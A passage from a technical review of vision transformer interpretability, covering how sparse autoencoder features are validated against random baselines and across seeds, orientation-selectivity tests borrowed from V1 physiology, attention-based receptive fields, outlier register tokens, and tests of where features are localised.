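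The edits also showed a weakness of large dictionaries. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match between features and labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the features' response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some of the extra features probably matched a label only because they responded to something that tends to accompany it. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though they tested only up to 4,096 features and used one vector per image.

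A test of this kind can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the inputs that activate a unit always form a set, and that calling the unit polysemantic only means that people have no single word for this set. They also work out which sets a unit can pick out. A basic SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a layer arranges objects along a line from small to large, one feature can pick out the large ones, but picking out the medium ones takes two, "not small" and "not large". Requiring several features to be active together can't select both the small and the large objects while excluding the medium ones. A concept may therefore be present in a simple form even if no single feature matches it.

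### Random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features.

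They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a language model, keeping some of the SAEs' weights fixed at random values. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer. "Concept accuracy" measures how well the single best feature predicts a property such as a text's topic, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject and leave others intact.

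| SAE | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with directions kept near their random start also scored 0.88 on automatic readability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. A high score on these measures therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the model's features.

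But the baselines are less random than they sound. "Near" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, and a vector that close can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Both SAEs with restricted decoders also had trainable encoders, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had a readability score above 0.7. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They compared trained and random features on CLIP only by eye, and some trained features looked clearer than random ones, but many did not.

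### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights give a different dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

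If a layer represents an angle, such as the orientation of a curve, as a point on a circle, one SAE might learn three directions 120° apart and another the same three turned by 60°. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any direction from the other SAE. At the common threshold of 0.7 for matching features, the two SAEs share no features, although they describe the same plane.

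Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, a small language model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features differed from one SAE to the next, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region each time. They were active less often than the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. Removing them also did much less damage to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to offset the difference in how often they were active.

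For a vision model, it is more useful to ask whether matching features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP by removing one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from a layer, then separately removing its closest match from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the encoder's output was at most half the size of the first effect. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, which is unsurprising because a random direction rarely lies close to a learned one. But this does make the test harder to pass by luck than most readability scores.

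Li also found a cheaper check that needs only the layer itself. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations over all patch tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Li's rule predicts that a pair will pass if this is at most 0.25. Two equally strong features with identical directions but an activation cosine of 0.8 give 0.4, so the rule predicts that they will fail. The rule was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting on the first set of test images.

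### A procedure for choosing and checking a unit

No single score can settle whether a unit is a good one, but the tests above fit together into a workable order.

1. Start with MLP neurons. They need no extra training and do not depend on a second random seed. Include residual-stream coordinates and random directions for comparison, particularly in tests of orientation selectivity, where a few units may look selective by chance.

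2. If the neurons respond to unrelated things, train SAEs on the same layer with at least two seeds and several dictionary sizes. Use patch tokens if the features should be local. Report how much variance the SAE explains, because readable features may cover only part of what the layer holds. In the setup that Pach and colleagues used for most of their results, the SAE explained 67%.

3. Apply every score to an untrained SAE and to SAEs with a random encoder or decoder as well. A score that hardly changes is not evidence of learning.

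4. Match the features across seeds with Li's rule, and treat those that recur as candidates for single units. If a group of features changes between seeds but spans the same region, study the region as one unit. This matters most for continuous properties such as orientation.

5. Look at images from the whole range of a feature's activations, including weak ones. Write down what the feature seems to detect, then test the description on new images and on pairs that differ in one attribute. An activation on one patch token is not enough to show that the feature depends only on that patch, because attention has already mixed in information from others.

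6. Remove the feature and measure what changes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of language models to predict which words a feature promotes, then removed the feature to check. By their thresholds, only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 had a coherent group of words on the output side. Some of the others may have jobs with no obvious name, such as changing which tokens the next layer attends to. A feature without a readable meaning can still be a working part of the model, so anyone tracing a hierarchy should keep it if removing it matters.

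## Testing a vision transformer for orientation selectivity

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested vision transformers much as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cats, by presenting patterns at different orientations and recording the responses. The outcome was hard to predict because attention can mix information from the whole image in the first layer.

### Gratings and recordings

The test images are 720 gratings that fade out away from the centre. They combine 36 orientations, 5° apart, with five stripe widths and four phases (stripe positions a quarter of a cycle apart). Mohan and colleagues passed them through encoders with fixed weights and recorded the activations at nine depths from the first layer to the last. They compared models by relative depth, where 0.5 means halfway through the layers.

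They recorded all three kinds of unit described in the previous section, but relied mainly on SAE features to count selective units. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for every layer, using patch tokens from only 256 photographs. They rotated the photographs at random because ordinary pictures contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones.

For each grating, they averaged a unit's response over all patch tokens, then combined the four phases by taking the root mean square, an idea borrowed from the energy model. They kept only the responses at the stripe width where the unit was most selective. The result was a tuning curve for each unit, which lists how strongly it responds to each of 36 orientations.

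The stripes are wide compared with the patches. In a 224-pixel-wide image with 14-pixel patches, the finest grating has about five cycles, so one light and one dark stripe together span about three patches. A patch usually contains a gradient or one edge. The test therefore doesn't detect units that respond to several fine stripes inside a patch.

### The orientation selectivity index

The orientation selectivity index (OSI) turns a tuning curve into a number between 0 and 1:

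$$\text{OSI}=\frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r_k}$$

Here $\tilde r_k$ is the response to orientation $\theta_k$ minus the unit's lowest response. Each response is treated as a vector with length $\tilde r_k$ and angle $2\theta_k$. The angle is doubled because a grating rotated by 180° is the same grating. The index is the length of the vectors' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 1 if only one orientation raises the response above its minimum, 0 if the vectors cancel, and undefined if the unit responds equally to all orientations.

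Take three invented units and six orientations:

| Unit | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | OSI | OSI without subtracting the lowest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For unit A, the longest arrow has length 3 and points to 120°. The two arrows of length 1 lie 60° to either side of it. Each adds 0.5 in the 120° direction, and their sideways parts cancel. The vector sum therefore has length 4, and dividing by the arrows' total length of 5 gives a score of 0.8. Unit C responds to horizontal and vertical stripes, whose arrows point in opposite directions and cancel, so it scores zero even though its response depends on orientation.

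Unit B's response hardly changes with orientation, but it gets the same score as unit A because Mohan and colleagues subtract the lowest response. They do this because transformer activations can be negative, and negative values would make the formula meaningless. Physiologists can use firing rates as they are, since these can't be negative, and they usually report one minus the result, called the circular variance. *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling* gives a mean circular variance of 0.6 to 0.7 for a detailed simulation of V1, in line with recordings, which corresponds to an OSI of 0.3 to 0.4. Because of the subtraction, a transformer unit with an OSI of 0.8 is not necessarily more selective than such a neuron.

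The choice of stripe width also raises the scores. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses the same formula with 36 orientations, but at the stripe width that gives the strongest response. If a unit responds strongly to wide stripes of any orientation and faintly to narrow vertical ones, that method gives a low score, while IRIS gives a high one because it uses the narrow stripes. In one respect, the index improves on an older one that compares only the preferred orientation with the one at right angles to it. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, found the older index poorly suited to quantitative work.

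### The shuffle test

Mohan and colleagues tested each unit's selectivity by repeatedly shuffling its orientation labels. For each shuffle, they randomly reassigned the 36 labels on each of the unit's five curves (one per stripe width), recomputed the OSI for each curve and kept the highest. A unit counts as selective if at most about 5% of the shuffles score as high as its real curve. The real score is also the highest of five, so the shuffled and real curves have the same advantage.

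Physiologists use similar tests to check whether a cell's tuning stands out from the variation in its responses between trials. In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, for example, the shuffled labels belong to separate trials. A frozen network's responses don't vary between trials, because the same image always gives the same activations. Shuffling its tuning curve therefore tests only whether similar orientations give similar responses.

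They nearly always do, because turning a grating by 5° barely changes the image. A unit whose response rises and falls once over the 180°, like a cosine, has an OSI of 0.5. In the simplest case, where all five curves have this shape, the best shuffled score stays below about 0.26 in 95% of shuffles, so the unit passes easily. It would pass just as easily if its response varied by only a thousandth of a percent. The share of units that pass is therefore hard to interpret without the share for an untrained network.

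### Tuning bandwidth and the similarity score

For units that pass, the tuning bandwidth measures how sharp the peak is. Mohan and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the responses and calculated how far the grating has to turn from the preferred orientation before the response falls halfway to the curve's floor. They take 15 to 40° as the range typical of V1. This range is generous, since even a plain cosine, which has no sharp peak, falls halfway to its minimum at 45°.

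The remaining measure, the representational similarity score, describes a whole layer instead of single units. It is the correlation, over all pairs of gratings, between the difference in the layer's responses and the difference in orientation. The response difference is $1-\cos(a_i,a_j)$, where $a_i$ is the average of the patch tokens for grating $i$. The orientation difference runs from 0 for parallel gratings to 1 for perpendicular ones.

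If gratings at 0°, 45° and 90° give response differences of 0.1 between neighbours and 0.2 between the outer two, the score is 1. It would be lower if parallel gratings with wide and narrow stripes also produced very different responses in the layer. A high score means that orientation influences the layer's response more than phase and stripe width do. Rotating the residual stream does not change the score, so the score is safer for comparing models than any count of units.

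### How selectivity changes with depth

The similarity score usually rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, but where it falls depends on how the encoder was trained.

| Encoder | Training objective | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | match images with their captions | rises, then falls |
| DeiT III | name the class of a photograph | rises, then falls |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | give consistent outputs for different views of an image | stays high to a relative depth of about 0.6 |
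| MAE | rebuild patches hidden from the encoder | still rising at the last layer |
| AIMv2 | predict successive image patches and text | collapses by a relative depth of about 0.1 |

The number of selective units changes in a similar way. MAE has the most in its late layers, and AIMv2 loses them earliest. DINOv3 has more selective units than DINOv2, and they are more broadly tuned, though bandwidths stay between 15 and 40° across the models.

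Mohan and colleagues compare the rise and fall to the primate visual system, where orientation selectivity is weak in the retina, peaks in V1 and declines in later areas. But any network that starts with pixels and ends with object categories might show the same pattern, whether or not it has cells like those in V1. MAE's exception makes sense on this view, because rebuilding hidden patches requires information about the orientation of their edges. AIMv2 is harder to explain, because it also has to predict image patches.

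They conclude that the training objective matters more than data or architecture. To check this, they compared three encoders that learn by matching images with text: OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2 (a successor to the encoder in Gemma 3). MetaCLIP differs from OpenCLIP only in its data, while SigLIP 2 differs in data, loss function and patch size. This is a reasonable check within one family, but across families only one or two encoders represent each objective, and different teams trained them on different data, so the conclusion is plausible but not secure.

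Within most families, models of different sizes, from about 22 million to over a billion parameters, had nearly the same curve once aligned by relative depth. AIMv2 was the exception again. Its versions all have 24 layers and differ only in width, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that extra width changes what a layer represents while extra depth does not. Two other families they tested, DINOv2 and DeiT III, provide evidence against this, because the small and base versions in each have 12 layers and differ in width, yet their curves overlap.

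A linear model could recover orientation from every layer of every encoder, explaining over 95% of the variance, even where the score fell. The score falls in the late layers because other properties have more influence there on which images have similar representations.

### Comparison with an untrained network

Mohan and colleagues followed one model, the 32-layer OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, through its training and compared its MLP neurons with those of the same network with random weights. By the end of training, the early and middle layers had more selective neurons than the random network, and this gain came early in training. The deep layers had fewer selective neurons than the random network.

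This is the study's best evidence that training builds orientation selectivity in the early layers, because smooth tuning curves alone cannot account for the gain. The comparison is necessary because some neurons in the deep layers passed the test before training. Finding selective neurons in a trained layer is therefore not enough to show that training made them selective. The comparison covers only the MLP neurons of this one model. It does not include bandwidths, so those of random networks might also fall within 15 to 40°.

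### Simple or complex

Averaging responses over phases removes the difference between simple and complex cells. Suppose a unit that behaves like a simple cell responds at 1 to one of four phases and 0 to the other three, while a unit that behaves like a complex cell responds at 0.5 to all four. The root mean square is 0.5 for both, so their tuning curves could be identical.

Averaging over patch tokens also mixes phases, so keeping the phases separate would not be enough to distinguish simple units from complex ones. The stripes fall differently on each patch, so even if each token responds to only one phase, some tokens will respond at every position of the grating. Their average stays fairly steady, which makes a simple unit look complex. Telling them apart requires recording a single token while the stripes move across its patch. The average also discards the location of each response,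 so the results cannot show that any unit has a local receptive field.

Physiologists avoid this problem by placing the stimulus inside the receptive fields of the neurons they record from, as in *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, which used gratings 1.5° across. Searching for the image that most activates a unit would not solve the problem. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) points out that the search ends with the same striped patch for a simple cell and a complex cell.

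Other studies of model units measure orientation tuning and phase sensitivity separately. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* reports circular variance, bandwidth and the modulation ratio F1/F0 for each unit. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines networks trained to predict mouse V1, plots a separate phase curve at each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width. A similar analysis of single patch tokens would show whether a transformer has anything like simple and complex cells.

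### Striped filters in the patch embedding

A vision transformer's weights connect directly to pixels only in the patch embedding, the linear map that turns pixels into patch tokens. This map applies the same weights to every patch, so each output coordinate is like a cell-plane whose cells are one patch apart. One can display each coordinate's weights as a small colour picture.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, showed pictures of the principal components of the model's filters, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. Many of these patterns contain oriented stripes. Using principal components is sensible because rotating the residual stream mixes the filters but hardly changes their components. However, a pattern can be a principal component without any unit detecting it. Principal components of patches cut from ordinary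 photographs are also striped, so the stripes may reflect what photographs are like more than what the encoder does with them.

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) observes that the stripes spread more widely than those in convolutional filters, and relates this to the transformer's ability to connect distant parts of an image. That link seems doubtful, since each pattern covers only one patch. The survey also compares principal components, which tend to spread out anyway, with individual AlexNet filters. The patterns also vary with training. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) found that those of DINOv2 and DeiT III look qualitatively different.

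A stricter comparison would use measurements. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) measured the phase of each first-layer filter in several convolutional models and compared the distribution of phases with that of receptive fields in macaque V1. All the models learned oriented filters, but none matched the cortex perfectly, and the stripes in the conventionally trained network's filters tended to be too fine.

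Because the embedding treats patches separately, a feature's response can also depend on where the grid falls. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer SAE feature for L-shaped corners that responds to a corner that fits the patch grid but not to one split between patches. Cortical receptive fields overlap, so V1 has no comparable gaps.

### Contrast in encoders and in people

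Orientation is only one part of early vision. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 45 image encoders with human observers on nine tests of contrast. They gave each encoder two images, such as a faint striped patch and a plain grey field, and used the angle between its two outputs to measure how differently it represented them.

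DINOv2 was the most human-like encoder overall, but no encoder followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree. DINOv2 showed a roughly similar peak, while OpenCLIP's sensitivity varied irregularly with stripe width. Agreement was better for masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. As the background pattern's contrast rose, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP needed roughly as much extra contrast in the test pattern as people do. These two also came closest to contrast constancy, the human tendency to see equal contrast as equal across stripe widths when the stripes are clearly visible.

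Part of the masking effect could come from the angle measure, so masking alone doesn't show that these encoders contain something like the division in Heeger's model, which vision scientists often use to explain masking. If a background adds a vector of length 2 to the output and the test pattern adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the test pattern turns the output by 27°. With a background of length 10, it turns the output by only 6°. This produces masking without any division inside the encoder. Cai and colleagues also tried other measures and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data.

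None of the nine tests varies orientation, and all use only the encoder's output. They make it more plausible that training on photographs leads to some of the same low-level behaviour as human vision, but they can't show which layers or units produce it.

### Whether the model uses orientation

A unit can be tuned to orientation without affecting anything the model does. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated photographs in steps of 1° and trained linear models to predict the angle from the vision encoders of four VLMs. The average error was below 3° for every set of images. They then showed two of the VLMs a picture of a dog beside a rotated copy and asked how far the copy had been rotated. LLaVA-OneVision answered 90° for 149 of the 180 rotations, and Qwen2.5-VL did so for 142.

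The encoder's output evidently holds information that the language model does not use, at least for this question. But the linear models' task was easy. They were trained on 80% of the rotations of one picture and tested on the rest, so most test images had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. When Gopinath and colleagues rotated the background behind an object in the LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 tests, estimates of the object's angle became almost random. The encoder's output changes smoothly as one picture turns, but this does not amount to a general code for orientation.

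Mohan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the orientation profile matters. They fine-tuned six encoders on nine visual tasks, keeping the layers before a chosen depth fixed, and report that the best starting depth was close to the depth where the similarity score peaked. For two sizes of DINOv3, both depths were about 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with MAE, whose score peaks at the last layer, because they also found that adapting only the last few layers works badly. A good layer to start fine-tuning from may also have useful properties other than its response to gratings.

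*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides more direct evidence. It found curve detectors in the second layer of a supervised vision transformer that each prefer one angle and together cover the full circle. It also used gradients to estimate which earlier features drive the curve detectors, and these included line detectors. The estimates cover only a few selected features, but they connect oriented line detectors to the curve detectors the network builds from them.

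### What a positive result supports

If a layer has many more selective units than its untrained counterpart, we can reasonably conclude that training has made the layer's average response depend more systematically on orientation. This partly supports the neocognitron's first commitment, one pattern per unit, as far as gratings can test it. It does not show that the units are simple cells or that they have local receptive fields.

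The easiest way to strengthen the result is to run every measurement, including bandwidth and the similarity score, on untrained copies of all the encoders. Each unit's highest and lowest responses should appear next to its OSI, preferably compared with how much its response varies across ordinary photographs. This would distinguish unit A from unit B in the table. Using the stripe width that produces the strongest response would make the scores easier to compare with physiology, and finer gratings would test the filters inside a patch.

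The next step is to test units on photographs, because a unit that responds to orientation in a full-field grating can respond to something else in a natural scene. One could use a unit's tuning curve to predict its response to edges in photographs, then check the prediction on edges of the same orientation that differ in colour, contrast and surroundings.

To find out whether the model uses these units, one could remove them and measure its accuracy on a task that depends on orientation, such as judging which way a line tilts. As a control, one could instead remove an equal number of untuned units with similar activity. The model probably relies on the tuned units for orientation if removing them lowers accuracy much more than the control does on the orientation task, but no more than the control does on tasks such as naming colours.

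## Testing which part of the image a feature depends on

The grating tests could not show which part of the image a response came from. We can work this out for a neocognitron cell from the wiring diagram, but not for a transformer unit, because any token can take in information from any patch. The comparison with receptive fields therefore fits less well than any other part of the template.

### Field width, layer by layer

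A neocognitron cell depends on every pixel that affects at least one of its inputs. If a cell has a row of five inputs spaced $d$ pixels apart, each with a receptive field $F$ pixels wide, its field is $F+4d$ pixels wide. With a spacing of one pixel, the fields of 5 and 9 pixels in the first module grow to 13 and 17 in the second. The image is 16 pixels wide, so a cell near the centre of the second C-layer depends on all of it. Fukushima did not give the spacing, but he wrote that the density of cells falls with depth, so 13 and 17 are minimums.

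In a vision transformer, the first attention layer already removes any such limit. The attention weights come from scores $s_{ij}$ for how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Softmax attention computes each weight with an exponential, which is never zero, so every token receives at least a little from every patch. In Gemma 3's vision encoder, each token draws on 4,096 patches in a single attention step.

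This formula does not include the distance between patches. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, point out that shuffling the tokens only shuffles the layer's outputs in the same way. They trained vision transformers with the patches in six different orders, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, stayed at about 37.5%. The layer gets information about distance only from position codes, which are learned vectors that the model adds to each token according to its patch's location. In the models of *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, nearby patches ended up with similar codes, which lets attention heads favour nearby patches if training rewards it.

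### Weights that change with the picture

Suppose a token attends to only two patches, its own and one other. If their scores are 2 and 0, its own patch gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of the attention weight. In a second image, the other patch matches better and scores 4. The token's own patch is unchanged and still scores 2, but it now gets only 12%. The token's receptive field has moved, although the model's parameters are the same.

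With thousands of patches, a slightly higher score adds little attention weight. If a token's own patch scores 2 and the other 4,095 score 0, its own patch gets 0.18% of the weight. To reach 88% again, it would need a score of about 10.3. Local attention in a large grid therefore requires large score differences, which the model has to learn.

A token's own patch can also influence it through the residual stream, which carries the token's earlier content forward however little attention the patch receives. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) showed how much this contributes in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They estimated the effective receptive field, the region that noticeably influences a token, by calculating how strongly small changes in each pixel would affect the token at the centre of the image. In a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip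 connections, this region grew gradually with depth. In the vision transformer, it became much more global about halfway through but kept a clear peak at the token's own patch. The peak was far weaker when they measured the attention layer's output before the model added it to the token.

In the last layer, the tokens still resembled the input patch at their own position more than other patches. Tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other edge patches. So a patch token probably holds information about its own patch, even late in the network. But the field maps are averages over 32 images, and an average can look smooth and centred even if the field has a different shape in every image.

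### Local attention in early layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* also introduced attention distance, a rough counterpart to the size of a receptive field. For one attention head and $N$ patches, it is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$. If we measure distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, a head that spreads its attention evenly over an 8 by 8 grid has a $D$ of 0.42. A head that attends only to a directly adjacent patch has a $D$ of 0.10.

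Raghu and colleagues found both local and global attention heads in the lowest layers of models trained on about 300 million images, and only global heads in the highest layers. The output of the most local heads was the most similar to that of a ResNet's early layers. When they trained their larger models on ImageNet alone, with about 1.3 million images, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse.

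Attention distance does not always grow with depth. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared several training methods and found more global heads in the first layers than around layers 3 to 6. In deeper layers, distances rose again in encoders trained with labels or by contrasting images, including CLIP, but stayed lower in those trained to rebuild hidden parts of an image.

Training techniques can also produce local attention without large amounts of data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes. They tried every combination of CutMix, AutoAugment and label smoothing. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment alters the pictures' colours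 and geometry, and label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain. The table gives the attention distance of the most local head in each model.

| Other techniques used | Without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.316 | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment | 0.254 | 0.009 |
| label smoothing | 0.315 | 0.024 |
| both | 0.210 | 0.008 |

CutMix has by far the largest effect on locality. AutoAugment on its own raised accuracy as much as CutMix did, from 49% to 55%, without producing a strongly local head, so higher accuracy alone does not explain locality. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the early layers to extract useful evidence from fragments of a picture. Training with plain masking instead of pasted rectangles could test this.

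The most local heads are a poor match for a convolutional filter, though. On this grid, all other patches are at least 0.10 away from the token's own patch, so a head with a mean attention distance of 0.008 must put at least 92% of its attention on that patch. A 3 by 3 filter that weighted its nine patches equally would have a mean distance of about 0.11. The head gives little attention to distant patches, but it also gives very little to neighbouring ones, whose input an S-cell needs.

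The effect was weaker on two other datasets, where combining all the techniques lowered the minimum from 0.317 to 0.199 and from 0.301 to 0.244. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each model only once, and each had 2.4 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Gemma 3's encoder.

Attention distance also describes only one layer at a time. A head in layer 10 may attend to an adjacent token that picked up information from the far side of the image in layer 3. The wiring of a standard vision transformer therefore doesn't enforce the neocognitron's second commitment, that receptive fields are bounded and grow with depth. Some early heads do tend to attend to nearby tokens, but this depends on training and has to be measured in each model.

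### Outlier tokens

A patch token sometimes carries very little information about its own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These outliers mostly lay on background patches that closely resembled their neighbours, and they began to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

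Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to read information from single tokens. These models predicted a patch's exact position 42% of the time from an ordinary token and 23% of the time from an outlier token. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But outliers were better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 17% from one ordinary token and 79% from one outlier. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, at 66% and 69%. The vision model apparently reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

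They removed the outliers from the patch tokens by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Some newer models are designed to use registers for a specific purpose. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds them to each image in a sequence to exchange information between images.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's base model to fewer than ten MLP neurons in layer 6. From the layers up to that point, they then selected the ten neurons most active on outliers. By copying these neurons' highest activation to chosen patches and setting it to zero elsewhere, they could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. They could also move them to an extra token outside the image without retraining, and accuracy hardly changed. Setting the neurons to zero without moving the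 outliers lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model evidently needs somewhere to store this information, but it matters little which patch holds it. A feature's position on an outlier token is therefore almost no guide to what the feature detects.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original tests on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found outliers in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers mainly to model size. The loss of local information was less clear in other models. In OpenCLIP's base model, for example, predictions of position from outliers were exactly right slightly more often than predictions from ordinary tokens (8% versus 7%), but were further off when wrong.

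Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches that dominate the attention map but have an ordinary norm, so it is safer to find outliers by measuring the norms directly than by looking for bright spots in the map.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Most descriptions of SAE features are based on the patches where the features are most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested whether those patches cause the activation. They trained SAEs on each layer of a CLIP encoder and used attribution, which works backwards from a feature's activation and assigns each input patch a share of it.

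One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the active patch might have concluded that the feature detected floors.

To check the attributions, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution than by the feature's own activation. This held even for features that seemed local, though by a smaller margin.

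They also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. They found few before layer 9, all of them active only on the class token, the extra token that summarises the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The count involves some subjective judgement, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that for most features, even late in the network, the location of the active patches is a fair first guide to which part of the image caused the activation.

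### Shifting the image by one patch

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, proposed a test that does not require attribution. They enlarge a picture to one patch wider and taller than the encoder's input, then take one crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. For CLIP's base model with 16-pixel patches (B/16), each crop has 14 by 14 patches. The crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels, shifted diagonally by one patch. If a feature depends on what is in those patches, its activation should stay on the same part of the picture in both crops.

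They measured movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the activity in one map would have to move to match the other. They first applied it to the class token's attention to the shared patches in the last layer, using 1,000 images. In B/16, attention to outlier tokens moved by 5.39 patches, and attention to ordinary tokens by 2.50. The gap was wider in two larger CLIP models, DINOv2 and DeiT III. In SigLIP 2, the distances were 7.18 for outlier tokens and 3.75 for ordinary ones.

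In B/16, two patches picked at random from the area the two crops share are about 6.8 patches apart on average, so after a tiny shift the outliers land almost anywhere. But the measure exaggerates the contrast with ordinary tokens. The distance is zero if attention covers all the patches evenly in both crops, whereas a single outlier that changes position can move most of the attention in its map.

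Ro and colleagues then gave each SAE feature in the last layer a score. They took the five images that activated the feature most, measured how far its activation moved between crops, and divided that distance by the diagonal of the shared area. In each model, most features had low scores and the rest had distinctly higher ones. They placed a threshold between the two groups and counted the features below it as stable. These made up 71% of features in B/16, 85% in the large model with 14-pixel patches (L/14), and 68% in a version of L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. The unstable 15% in L/14 is close to Han and colleagues' 14%, but the criteria differ so much that this could be a coincidence.

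Features classed as "stable" could still move a few patches. The threshold for B/16 was 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of 2.6 patches. In the two larger models, the threshold corresponds to 4.2 patches, about three times the length of the diagonal shift (1.4 patches). Many stable features probably moved much less, and Ro and colleagues show one whose score is equivalent to about half a patch. Before calling a feature local, one should therefore check its own score, not just its group.

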